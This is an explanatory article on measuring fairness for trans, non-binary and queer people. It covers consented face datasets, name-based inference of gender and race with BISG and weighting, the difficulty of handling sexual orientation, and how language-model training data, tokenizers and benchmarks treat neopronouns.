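| FHIBE | 1,981 | 81 countries or regions | Pronouns, with the option "Prefer not to say" |

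In the first version of the dataset, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) used "N/A" both for people who preferred not to say and for answers that the team removed while cleaning the data. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, they called their own categories "over simplistic".

Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues (2022) set out the second version's longer list in its design paper, *Casual Conversations v2*. They planned to show participants a definition of each term, which matters because many people have never had to call themselves "cis". Naming cisgender people also avoids implying that trans men are not men, as a list of "man", "woman" and "transgender" would. But participants can choose only one answer, so a non-binary person who also considers himself a trans man must leave out one of the two.

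According to *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023), participants also reported their age, languages, country and region, details of appearance such as hair colour and tattoos, and disability. The disability label has yes-or-no fields for vision, hearing, mobility and dexterity, speech, cognitive conditions, and use of assistive technology. Participants could skip any question. The designers left out race and ethnicity because countries define them differently, and had trained annotators rate skin tone instead.

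Sony asked for ancestry as well as skin tone. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) also lists age, nationality, height, weight and, optionally, disability and pregnancy among the self-reported information. One passage mentions gender identity and biological sex, but the detailed list of labels includes pronouns instead. Sony's staff accepted the pronouns as reported.

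None of the three datasets has a label for intersex people. The revised list of options for Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of speech, includes one, but it mixes up sex and gender, as some of the UK surveys do. Mozilla Foundation's *Expanding gender options on Common Voice* lists "Intersex" with "Transgender" and "Non-binary" under the single heading "Sex or Gender", although Mozilla says that the tags are not mutually exclusive.

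Of the two companies, only Sony has published its costs. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total was about $383 per participant, excluding the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Sony required its contractors to pay at least the local minimum wage. Meta reports in its papers that participants were paid, but does not give the amount.

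### Too few people for an error rate

The first Casual Conversations dataset worked well for the groups its makers had planned for. Participants were split about equally among light, medium and dark skin, so Hazirbas and colleagues could show that the five winning entries in a contest to detect faked videos performed worst on people with darker skin.

Only 0.1 percent of participants, about three people, chose "Other", but the paper still reports separate scores for them. The team tested three programs that estimate age from a face, using two videos per participant. The programs' precision was 67, 100 and 83 percent on "Other", compared with 38, 42 and 54 percent overall. The scores for "Other" match four, six and five correct answers out of six, which fits three people with two videos each. That is too few videos to show that the programs work best on this group. The dataset also cannot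 show how many trans people took part, since trans men and women could answer "Male" or "Female".

The second version did better. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) included it in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, an audit of speech collections, because its videos have sound. They found that 1.44 percent of its participants, about 80 people, were trans or non-binary, and judged such numbers too small to measure disparities reliably.

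Those 80 people appear in nearly 400 recordings, almost five each, but a tester learns little about other people's faces from five recordings of one person. If the 80 were split equally among trans men, trans women and non-binary people, each group would have about 27 members, and a single person could shift a group's error rate by almost four percentage points. A tester might notice a gap as wide as the one for trans men in the 2019 audit of gender classifiers, but a five-point gap would fall within the margin of error.

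For FHIBE, Hutiri and Hoag report an approximate balance on pronouns and refer readers to a supplement of the *Nature* article for the size of each group, which matters for calculating an error rate for people who use neither "she" nor "he". Pronouns alone are not enough to calculate an error rate for trans people, because a trans woman who uses "she" is grouped with cisgender women. That grouping is right for most purposes, but it hides any errors that affect trans women in particular.

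### What FHIBE revealed

Hutiri and Hoag list nine tasks on which FHIBE's makers tested the dataset, including detecting faces, checking whether two pictures show the same person, and answering questions about a picture. Particle.news' *Sony AI Releases Consent-Based Global Image Benchmark to Audit Bias* reports that the early results confirmed known biases in widely used models and revealed new failures. Accuracy was lower for people who use "she/her", and models' answers about people's occupations reinforced stereotypes.

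Sony, which made FHIBE, also compared it with 27 existing datasets of people and found that it set a higher standard for consent and diversity, according to a press release published by Nature Asia. The datasheet is more open than most about the sample's limits. Younger people and people of African or Asian ancestry are over-represented. Every participant had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China and of four US states, including California and Texas, could not take part.

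The result for "she/her" is useful because both pronoun groups are large, but it doesn't show whether the same models fail more often on trans or non-binary people.

### The dilemma

Face recognition that can recognize people after they transition could let a trans woman through an automatic passport gate without delay. It could also match her with photographs from before her transition and reveal to a stranger that she is trans. The benefit and the harm come from the same ability, so better data on trans faces increases both. Leaving trans people out of test data does not protect them, because companies can deploy the software anyway, and nobody measures how often it fails on them.

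Sheppard and colleagues describe the same conflict for voices. Speech systems may work badly for queer speakers who are missing from the data, but a public collection of labelled queer speech could help someone build software that guesses a speaker's gender identity or sexuality.

Participants in consented datasets can still be identified. The sample record that Porgali and colleagues print has the label "transgender man" alongside the person's age, state, languages, hair and eye colour, and video file name. Participants' names are absent, but someone who knows a participant could identify them without one.

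Sony withheld more, publishing disability, pregnancy and country of residence only as totals, so they do not appear in individual records. Outside researchers therefore cannot use the public files to calculate an error rate for disabled people, as they can with Meta's second dataset. Pronouns remain attached to each photograph, although Hutiri and Hoag warn that in some countries they could expose a person to discrimination. The city where the person took the picture also remains attached, and it will often reveal the country of residence.

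### Consent

Asking for consent lets people judge the risk for themselves. Sony told its participants that strangers might misuse their pictures, for example to make deepfakes, and let them decline to give pronouns. The people in the HRT dataset had no such chance. Many had accepted the risks of being visible on YouTube, but they had not agreed to help train face recognition.

But consent also affects who ends up in the data. People who would be in danger if others learned they were trans have the most reason to refuse, to choose "Prefer not to say" or to give an answer that attracts no attention. Sheppard and colleagues found nobody labelled "transgender" or "non-binary" among 94,911 speakers in Common Voice, although anyone with a microphone can contribute and both labels were available. Some trans and non-binary people have very probably contributed without saying so. A test based on volunteers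 may therefore miss the people for whom an error would be most dangerous.

### Restricted access and evaluation-only licences

An evaluation-only licence lets developers test a system on the data but not train one with it. It is meant to stop anyone from using the gender labels to train a model to identify trans people.

The terms are less strict than the name suggests. The first version of Casual Conversations prohibits training with the labels but allows training on the videos without them, according to Facebook AI's summary page, *Casual Conversations dataset*. Sheppard and colleagues list the second version as closed to training, but Porgali and colleagues permit training as long as developers do not use the labels for age, gender, disability or appearance. FHIBE has the strictest terms. Developers may use it to train only tools that detect or reduce bias, and may not try to identify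 participants or predict their gender or race. Those terms seem to rule out repeating the 2019 audit on FHIBE, since testing a gender classifier means having it predict people's gender.

A licence works only if people obey it. The HRT dataset also had a release agreement, but copies still reached people who had never signed it. Sony records who downloads FHIBE and what they intend to use it for, but does not track what they do with the files, so its records are more useful for contacting honest users than for detecting misuse.

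### Withdrawal and deletion

Participants in the second Casual Conversations dataset can withdraw their data at any time. Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 dataset* gives an email address for withdrawal requests but does not mention copies that researchers have already downloaded.

Participants can ask Sony to delete some or all of their data and still keep their payment. Sony checks the person's identity, publishes a new version of the dataset without the images, and emails every user asking them to delete the old one. It has committed to handling requests within 30 days for as long as the dataset is available. Sony also told participants that withdrawal cannot undo publications or software that others have already made from their data.

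The researchers behind the 2019 audit went further and destroyed their Instagram pictures after use, so those files cannot leak.

### Recruiting trans and non-binary people directly

General recruitment is an expensive way to fill the gap. The 2019 audit used 350 photographs per hashtag. If trans and non-binary people made up the same share of recruits as in the second Casual Conversations dataset, a company would need more than 24,000 participants to find 350 of them. At Sony's price for collecting images, about $156 per person, that would cost nearly $3.8 million before any checks or legal work.

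Sheppard and colleagues describe two speech collections made by members of the queer community. The makers recruited speakers through social media and, in one case, also by word of mouth. One collection has 14 speakers, all outside the gender binary, and the other has 20 speakers with a range of masculine identities. Participants in both described their gender in their own words.

Such a collection needs far fewer people, but if every participant is trans or non-binary, anyone who recognises a face or voice learns something private about that person, as with the HRT dataset. The researcher who made the 14-speaker collection therefore meets each applicant to discuss their plans before releasing the recordings. This is practical for a small collection with few applicants, but would be much harder for a benchmark that every developer of face recognition is supposed to use.

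## Inferring gender, race and sexual orientation when nobody was asked

Many datasets contain neither photographs nor a column for gender. A database of scientific articles lists little about authors except their names, and US car lenders are generally not allowed to ask applicants their race or sex. Researchers who want to compare groups in such data often estimate the missing labels, usually starting from names. This practice is known as imputation.

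### From a name to a label

Most name-based tools start with a reference list of people whose gender is on record, such as the US Social Security Administration's list of baby names. The developer calculates what share of the people with each name are female. To classify a new person, the software looks up their first name and uses that share as the probability that the person is a woman. It then assigns a label, usually whichever gender has a probability above 50 percent.

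Turning a probability into a label loses information. Suppose 100 people have names that each belong to women 70 percent of the time. About 70 of these people are women, but a cut-off at 50 percent labels all 100 as women, so about 30 labels are wrong. A stricter cut-off of 80 percent avoids those errors by leaving all 100 people out. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a critical review of how language-technology researchers use names, objects to both choices because the first produces systematic errors and the second changes who is in the study.

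A researcher who only needs a total can skip the labels and add up the probabilities, which gives the right answer of 70. But this works only if the people on the reference list resemble the people in the study. "Andrea" is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's in Italy. Even a list from the right profession can mislead. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of the American Sociological Association, whose members are 56 percent women but whose section on sex and gender is 83 percent women. A reference list of all members would probably give too few women for that section, because a Leslie who studies gender is more likely to be a woman than the average Leslie in the association.

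### Weighting each person by probability

Most studies compare groups, for example by asking whether employers hire women less often than men. The simplest way is to label everyone with a cut-off and compare the two sets of people. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, analysed this method and proposed an alternative that uses the probabilities directly. To estimate the hiring rate for women, the researcher counts each person as a fraction of a woman:

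hiring rate for women = sum of (probability of being a woman × outcome) ÷ sum of (probability of being a woman)

The outcome is 1 for someone who got the job and 0 for someone who did not. The rate for men uses the probability of being a man instead.

In a large sample, this weighted estimate is correct if gender and outcome are uncorrelated among people with the same name. Otherwise it is biased. Chen and colleagues prove that the error in the women's rate equals the negative of the average covariance between being a woman and the outcome among people with the same name, divided by the share of women in the data.

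In an invented example, 200 people apply for jobs. Half have mostly female names, and 70 of those 100 people are women. The other half have mostly male names, and 70 of them are men, so there are 100 women and 100 men in total. One employer reads only the names and accepts 40 percent of the people with mostly female names and 60 percent of those with mostly male names. Another employer meets everyone and accepts 40 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men, whatever their names. The table shows the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates, in percentage points.

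| Employer | True gap | Estimate with a 50% cut-off | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only names | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Meets the applicants | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

With the first employer, a man with a mostly female name does exactly as badly as a woman with that name. Gender makes no difference beyond the name, so weighting gives the right answer, while the cut-off exaggerates the gap. With the second employer, women do worse than men who have the same names. The covariance is −0.042 and women are half of the applicants, so the weighted rate is 8.4 points too high for women and 8.4 points too low for men, and most of the gap disappears from the estimate.

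A weighted estimate based on location can also overstate a group's disadvantage. This happens when a lender favours applicants from the group over their neighbours, but the group mostly lives in areas where few people get loans.

### Why the estimate for non-binary people is always zero

A gender-inference tool with only two categories gives each person a probability of being a woman and a probability of being a man, and the two add up to one. Summed over a dataset, these probabilities account for everyone in it, so the estimated number of non-binary people is zero, however many there are. Weighting by these probabilities does not help, because it divides each non-binary person between the two categories.

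A probability near 50 percent means that about half of the people with that name on the reference list were women and half were men, not that someone with the name is likely to be non-binary. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their name chose a gender-neutral one. Name tools either drop these people as too uncertain or guess their gender.

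US birth records contain no non-binary babies, as Lockhart and colleagues point out, so a longer reference list drawn from them would not help a tool identify non-binary people. A list of adults who had described their own gender could include a third value, and adding up the probabilities for that value could then give a rough total of non-binary people. But a tool that picks the most likely value for each name would still label someone non-binary only if non-binary people were the largest group with that name.

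Some researchers acknowledge the problem and use the tools anyway. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of co-authorship in computer science, used four tools to infer gender and states that none could correctly label any non-binary faculty member.

### How often the tools are wrong, and for whom

Lockhart and colleagues compared tools' guesses with what people said about themselves, whereas earlier tests had often compared them with human guesses. They emailed 139,882 addresses of people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 people (14 percent) took the survey. Respondents were asked their current gender and, in a separate question, whether they were transgender. The researchers then ran the published names through four gender tools and four race tools.

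The table gives the results for genderize.io, the most popular gender tool. It leaves out people for whom the tool returned no answer.

| Group | Wrong gender labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.6 |
| Chinese men | 13 |
| Chinese women | 43 |
| Trans men | 8 |
| All trans people | 57 |
| Non-binary people | 100 |

The tool misclassified women 3.5 times as often as men. A study that relied on it would undercount women, especially Chinese women, partly because English-language databases write Chinese names in the Latin alphabet without tone marks. For example, a masculine Mandarin name and a feminine one both become "Zhang Wei", and extra training data cannot recover the difference.

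Just over half of the trans respondents were non-binary, and they accounted for 92 percent of the errors among trans people. The error rate for trans men was 8 percent, far below the roughly 30 percent that face classifiers reached in the 2019 audit. Many trans people choose a name that fits their gender, which may make a first name a better guide to identity than a face. But only about 50 trans respondents described themselves as men or women, so the error rate for them is imprecise.

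The most accurate tool for inferring race mislabelled 14 percent of people, even though the researchers counted partly correct answers as correct. Its error rate was below 10 percent for White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese respondents, but between 55 and 80 percent for those who were Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or who described themselves as "Other". Chinese names therefore predict ethnicity well, though they predict gender poorly. Many Black and White Americans have similar names, which Lockhart and colleagues attribute to the history of slavery.

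Such errors also vary within groups, so one adjustment per group would not fully correct them. Tools recognised Black scholars more often if a parent had a PhD than if their parents had not attended college. The pattern was reversed for Indian scholars. The gender tool was wrong 60 percent more often for cisgender people with disabilities than for those without, so a study comparing disabled women with other women could find a difference caused by labelling errors.

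Most of the people contacted did not reply, so the overall error rate may not hold for all authors, let alone for people in other jobs. Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to generalize better.

### Race from a surname and an address

US researchers often combine the surname with an address to estimate race. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 to study disparities in health care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, adopted it to look for discrimination by lenders. Federal law generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages, so the regulator had no reported race to check for car loans. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the calculation:

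1. Look up the surname in a census list. For example, 73 percent of people called Smith report that they are non-Hispanic White, so every Smith starts with a 73 percent probability of being White.
2. Find the small census area that contains the person's address.
3. For each of six racial and ethnic groups, work out what share of the group's adults in the whole country live in that area.
4. Multiply each surname probability by the matching share, then rescale the six results so that they add up to one.

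If an area is home to 0.01 percent of the country's White adults and 0.04 percent of its Black adults, the odds that a resident is Black rather than White are four times as high as the surname alone suggests. Edgeworth Economics' *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016), a critical article by a consultancy, gives the example of a "Ms. Smith" whose neighbourhood in Washington, D.C., is 67.2 percent White. Combining her surname and location gives a 74.7 percent probability that she is White, hardly different from the figure for her surname alone, and a 20.4 percent probability that she is Black.

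BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is only roughly true. People called Kim and people called Nguyen both count as Asian, but their geographic distributions differ. Greengard and Gelman proposed using voter files that show surnames and locations together, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025). The surname list the CFPB used also covered only names held by at least 100 people, so the regulator dropped everyone else, about a tenth of the population.

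Mortgage lenders collect data on race, so researchers can use mortgage records to test BISG. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, found that BISG predicted reported race better than the other methods tested, which used surname, location or a simpler combination. But a method that predicts race well can still misestimate the gap between groups.

Chen and colleagues estimated applicants' race in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using location alone because the public records leave out surnames. Assigning applicants a race when its estimated probability passed a cut-off overstated how much less often lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. The Black and Hispanic applicants labelled this way lived in areas where their own group was concentrated, and they had lower approval rates than Black and Hispanic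 applicants elsewhere. Higher cut-offs increased the error and left more people unlabelled (6.5 percent at a cut-off of 50 percent, 63 percent at 90 percent). Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group instead understated the gap in approval rates.

These errors had practical consequences, because the regulator used BISG to support a $98 million fine against the car-loan company Ally. According to Edgeworth Economics, the regulator summed the probabilities to estimate how many borrowers belonged to minorities instead of assigning each borrower to one race, which avoids the worst problem with cut-offs. Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* (2014) reported that a study for an industry association still found significant bias and high error rates in the regulator's method. Lenders had an obvious interest in that conclusion,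 but the work on mortgages suggests that their general concern was reasonable. The regulator, however, had few other ways to look for racial differences in loans for which the law kept race off the form.

### Language models that leave names unlabelled

Researchers have begun to replace tools that infer gender or race from names with large language models, which can recognise names from many cultures. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested three of these models against older tools. They tested race inference on a sample of 19,998 voters from North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race.

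Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, was correct for 89.3 percent of the voters it labelled, the highest figure of any tool. But it labelled only half of all the voters, and mostly refused or answered "Unknown" for the rest. An older tool called pyethnicity was correct for 90.0 percent of the voters Haiku labelled, so Haiku's apparent advantage came from leaving out the harder names.

Leaving names out can bias a study even if every remaining label is correct. Haiku returned "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, which made the study's estimate of the difference in average age between White and Black voters six years too large. The true difference was 4.3 years.

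The same data can be used to test the weighted estimate. Black voters in the sample were 52.9 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats. Assigning each voter a single label understated this gap by 36 to 65 percent, depending on the tool, and weighting understated it by 58 to 81 percent. The case resembles that of the employer who meets the applicants, because Black and White voters with the same surname still tend to register differently.

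A newer method called BIRDiE came within 1.2 points of the true gap. It starts from a different assumption, that a name tells you nothing more about the outcome once you know the person's race and location. The hiring example shows why this can work. The second employer accepts 46 percent of people with mostly female names and 54 percent of those with mostly male names. If only gender matters, the rates for women (*w*) and men (*m*) must satisfy two equations:

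0.7*w* + 0.3*m* = 46

0.3*w* + 0.7*m* = 54

The solution is 40 percent for women and 60 percent for men, which is correct. But for the employer who reads only names, the same reasoning gives a gap of 50 points instead of 8. A researcher therefore needs to know something about how the decisions were made before choosing a method. Pipal and colleagues add that no validated method of this kind exists yet for gender or for names outside the United States.

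### Can an illegitimate label give a valid result?

Some critics think nobody should guess another person's gender from a name, however accurate the guess. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, agree with much of this criticism but defend some uses of such guesses.

They call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. By this standard, every prediction is illegitimate to some degree. Even a correct guess treats gender as something others can identify, reinforces the link between certain names and certain genders, and sorts people into fixed categories. An illegitimate prediction in this sense can still be acceptable, but anyone who makes one needs a good reason and should go no further than that reason requires.

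A classification can be valid without being legitimate. An oppressive state, for example, might accurately identify the members of a group in order to mistreat them. Dong and Wang argue that estimates of gender inequality can likewise be valid even though the labels they rely on are illegitimate.

Their argument relies on the trans writer Julia Serano's distinction between *traditional sexism*, which targets women and femininity, and *oppositional sexism*, which targets people who depart from gender norms, including trans and non-binary people. A recruiter who dislikes hiring women acts on perceived gender, so a label inferred from a name can help measure traditional sexism even if it misgenders the applicant.

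The same label cannot measure oppositional sexism, because it does not show who is trans or non-binary. A company could pass an audit based on such labels while turning away every applicant it knew to be trans.

Dong and Wang therefore accept imputation only if no other reasonable method can provide the same benefit. Researchers should define the label narrowly, for example as "perceived gender based on a resume", and could ask recruiters how they perceive the names. They should use probabilities instead of single labels and publish results only for groups. These conditions exclude most commercial uses, such as the guesses that X and other social platforms make about users' gender to target advertising. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) studied these guesses in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, using a survey of 1,523 people.

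Gautam, Os Keyes and their colleagues find it acceptable to study which names a language model associates with which gender, and marginally acceptable to test a model on invented people with typically female names. They reject any result about real people that depends only on the assumption that names reveal identity. A count of women among scientific authors would be unacceptable unless someone had asked those authors their gender.

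One of their reasons is that nobody can know the error rate without self-reported data from the same population. A survey of US social scientists is little help in estimating the error rate for users in India. Another reason is the harm to individuals. Researchers have published lists of language-technology authors with a binary gender beside each name, and Gautam and colleagues report that these lists misgender some scientists and use the former names of some who are trans. Three of the four people who wrote the review are trans and have names that such tools probably cannot interpret.

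The two positions overlap, because Gautam and colleagues accept research on how people perceive names, which covers much of what Dong and Wang want to defend. Lockhart and colleagues similarly recommend using names to study how others classify people, but not to study identity. For example, researchers can send employers identical applications under different names to study discrimination without labelling any real applicant.

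The main disagreement is over statistics about existing people, such as the share of papers by women. Researchers who produce these statistics often concede that asking people would be better. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*, which describes a dataset of UK researchers, says that self-identification is the most valid approach but not feasible at that scale. Self-identification is usually impossible for people in historical records.

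Dong and Wang are too optimistic about how much one of their remedies, using probabilities instead of single labels, improves validity. They recommend it because it can bring estimates closer to self-reported data, but in the North Carolina test, weighting by probability understated the gap even more than single labels did. Part of their case still holds, because if weighting tends to shrink a gap, a researcher who still finds a large one has good evidence that it exists. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence that none exists, so it does not justify reporting that men and women fared equally.

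Gautam and colleagues are right that the error rate has to come from people's own answers, but researchers do not have to ask everyone. Lockhart and colleagues suggest surveying part of the population to measure the bias, then reporting only totals. The survey could also include the non-binary authors whom the name tool misses. But if the survey is large and representative enough, the researcher may no longer need the names.

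### Sexual orientation

First names reveal little about sexual orientation, and researchers generally do not try to infer it from them. They rarely have data on it from other sources either. Tomasev, McKee and colleagues argue in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021) that most of the usual fairness tests cannot be used without this data.

A system passes one common test, *demographic parity*, if it gives good outcomes to the same share of each group. To apply the test to a hiring tool, an auditor would compare the proportion of gay applicants who were shortlisted with the proportion of straight applicants who were. The auditor cannot calculate either proportion without knowing which applicants are gay.

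Weighting does not solve this problem. If the auditor assigns every applicant the same probability of being gay, such as the national share, the formula produces the same estimated shortlisting rate for gay and straight people, even if the tool rejects every gay applicant.

Tomasev and colleagues give three reasons why the labels are missing. The people who designed the dataset may never have thought to ask. Asking may be illegal, or answering may be dangerous. And sexual orientation may be impossible to measure in some cases, because it can change over time and between social settings.

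Developers could try to infer orientation from richer data, such as online activity or doctors' notes. Researchers have built models that infer it from doctors' notes to check the quality of care for gay patients, but the models may also identify patients who never told their doctor. In countries that punish homosexuality, a correct guess can lead to arrest or violence. Publishing only totals, as Dong and Wang advise for gender, would not remove this risk, because someone still has to create a file with an estimate for each person.

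Leaving orientation unknown can also hide a model's failures. Tomasev and colleagues describe a model that predicts who will contract HIV, so that doctors can offer preventive medicine. In one test it identified 46.4 percent of future cases among men and none among women. The researchers could see this failure because the records included sex. If the model had worked much worse for bisexual men than for gay men, records without orientation would not have shown it.

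Some fairness methods work without data on who belongs to which group. *Individual fairness* requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. *Adversarially reweighted learning* searches the available data for groups of people on whom a model makes many errors and trains the model to do better on them. It can help gay people only if other information in the data distinguishes them. *Distributionally robust optimisation* trains a model to limit the harm to the worst-off group of a given size, whoever is in it.

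Such methods may improve a system, but they cannot show that it is fair to a particular small group. If a model is wrong about 10 percent of people, it could be wrong about every member of a group making up 5 percent of the population. Ruling this out without labels would require an overall error rate well below 5 percent.

Experiments can provide more direct evidence. In one study that Tomasev and colleagues cite, human graders gave lower scores to résumés that mentioned something associated with being queer than to the same résumés without it. An auditor can run both versions through a hiring model and compare the scores without knowing any real applicant's orientation. But the test covers only applicants whose résumés contain such a clue. It would not reveal that a model gives gay applicants lower scores because of something else, such as a gap in employment after they left a hostile workplace.

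## Pronouns and gender in language-model training and test data

Training text for language models has no separate field for gender, but English writers mark gender when they call someone "he" or "she". Models learn from such sentences which pronouns tend to go with which people. Many non-binary people use singular "they". Some use neopronouns (newer sets such as *xe/xem/xyr* and *ze/hir*), which are rare in ordinary text.

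### Deciding whom a pronoun refers to

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. Programs that extract facts from documents often depend on it. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) gives the example of an error in which a program that reads résumés misses some of a candidate's jobs because he has transitioned and changed his pronouns.

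Most earlier test sets for gender bias in coreference resolution contained only "he" and "she". One from 2018 also had "they", but the systems its makers tested could not handle it. Cao and Daumé built GICoref, a test set of 95 documents consisting of Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction used with the writers' permission. "They" makes up 35 percent of the pronouns, and neopronouns make up 18 percent. Some of the people in the documents change their name or pronouns partway through. Both researchers annotated every document by hand and marked places where the text misgendered someone.

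They ran five freely available systems, which dated from 2010 to 2017, and scored them by F1. This combines precision (*P*), the share of a system's links that were correct, with recall (*R*), the share of the correct links that it found:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

The best system had an F1 score of about 34 percent. Another, a neural system from Stanford, also had an F1 of 34 percent, with a precision of 59 percent and a recall of 24 percent. It had reached 60 percent on a standard benchmark.

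Pronouns may not explain that whole drop, because fan fiction differs from the benchmark's texts in other ways. Cao and Daumé also tested pronouns more specifically, by counting how often each system detected that a word was a pronoun, whether or not it then linked the word to the right person. The systems detected at least 95 percent of the uses of "he" and "she", about 90 percent of the uses of "they", and 13 percent of the neopronouns, with two systems detecting no neopronouns.

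People also rely on gender to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In a separate experiment, crowdworkers read Wikipedia passages and chose between two names for a pronoun. Their accuracy fell significantly when the researchers replaced "he" and "she" with neutral pronouns. Such assumptions about gender can end up in the data as correct answers, as they can with image labels.

### How researchers define gender

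*Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) reviews 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, in two rounds. In each round, about half of the papers never explained what they meant by gender. In the first round, 118 of 126 papers (93.6 percent) considered only men and women. In the second, which covered papers from 2020 and 2021, 41 of 50 did (82 percent).

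That looks like progress, but the second sample was small and the team collected it differently. Nine of its papers included more than two genders in their theory, but more than half of those had trouble doing so in practice, for example because their data contained few non-binary people.

Some researchers keep two gender categories so their results will fit existing datasets. The survey quotes one pair who did this and said they were not rejecting non-binary gender. Devinney and colleagues reply that the choice rejects it anyway. The reasoning is also circular, as it was for image labels.

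The papers had no gender column, so they used substitutes. Of the 176 papers, 52 used pronouns, 46 used lists of words such as "mother", and 29 used first names, which have the problems described in the previous section.

### Pages that a word filter removes

Developers usually filter web text before training a model on it. Google trained its T5 model on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages that excludes every page containing a word on a blocklist. The blocklist, which includes "sex", came from a project to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

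The audit *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 100,000 of the pages the filter had removed and sorted them automatically into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, religion or infant care.

The researchers then searched for 22 kinds of identity term and measured how strongly each was associated with removal, using pointwise mutual information:

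PMI = log [P(term and removal) ÷ (P(term) × P(removal))]

The value is zero if pages with the term are removed no more often than others, and higher if they are removed more often. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, above those for race and ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages, they judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" not to be offensive or sexual. Several of these pages discussed same-sex marriage or dating. The filter mostly removed what its makers intended, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

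The same problem occurs with race. The filter removed 42 percent of the pages that a dialect model classified as African American English, compared with 6.2 percent of those it classified as White-aligned English. These labels are inferred and some may be wrong, but the gap is very large.

The 22 search terms included "transgender" and "non-binary" but not "intersex". Any page that uses "sex characteristics" or "sex assigned at birth" contains a blocked word, so the filter would have removed much of the plainest explanatory writing about intersex and trans people. The researchers did not count such pages. They also did not compare models trained with and without the filter, so their expectation that models will do worse on text about minorities is plausible but untested.

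T5 splits text into units using a vocabulary built from the filtered pages. Those pages no longer contained the word "sex", so T5 splits it into "s" and "ex".

### Pronouns in pieces

Something similar happens to neopronouns in unfiltered text, simply because they are rare. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into units, called tokens, before a model processes it. A common method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary in three steps:

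1. Start with single characters.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, and add the combined pair to the vocabulary as a new unit.
3. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

The tokenizer keeps "her" as one token because the word is common, but splits the rarer "xem" into "x" and "em". In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) found that forms of "he" and "she" averaged 1.20 tokens, while neopronoun forms averaged 1.87. The fragment "em" also appears in many unrelated words, which may make it harder for a model to learn that "xem" is a pronoun.

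Researchers tested how Pythia, a family of small open models, handles the grammar of pronouns. They made sentences ungrammatical by putting a word such as "the" or "these" before a pronoun, then checked whether the model assigned the ungrammatical version a higher probability than the correct one. The smallest model did so 85 percent of the time for "xe", 24 percent for "he" and 17 percent for "she".

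The attempted repair gave every form of "xe" its own token. The team then continued training the model on Wikipedia biographies in which they had changed some of the pronouns to "xe". They measured how often the model chose the right pronoun for someone whose pronouns the text had just stated. With a tenth of the data changed, the smallest model's results for "xe" were:

| Version of the model | Correct (%) |
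|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 |
| More training, old tokenizer | 14.5 |
| More training, new tokens | 37.8 |
| New tokens, training only the part that represents tokens | 53.6 |

The best result, 58.4 percent, came when half of the data used "xe". The new tokens helped, since the second and third versions differed only in how the tokenizer treated the pronoun. But the version that reached 53.6 percent fell from 97 to 85 percent on "he". The team considered this acceptable because it helped the worst-served group, though a developer with more users who go by "he" than by "xe" might disagree.

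The experiment covered one neopronoun and models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

### Testing whether a model respects stated pronouns

Two benchmarks from 2023, MISGENDERED and TANGO, set the pattern for misgendering tests. In MISGENDERED, the first sentence states a person's pronouns and the second has a blank for the model to fill. One item states that Aamari's pronouns are *xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself*, mentions that Aamari takes great photos, and asks the model to complete "The beautiful photo here is", for which the right answer is "xyrs". MISGENDERED combines ten templates for each of five grammatical forms with many names and pronouns to produce 3.8 million items. TANGO instead has the model continue a text freely, and it also includes prompts in which someone discloses their gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid".

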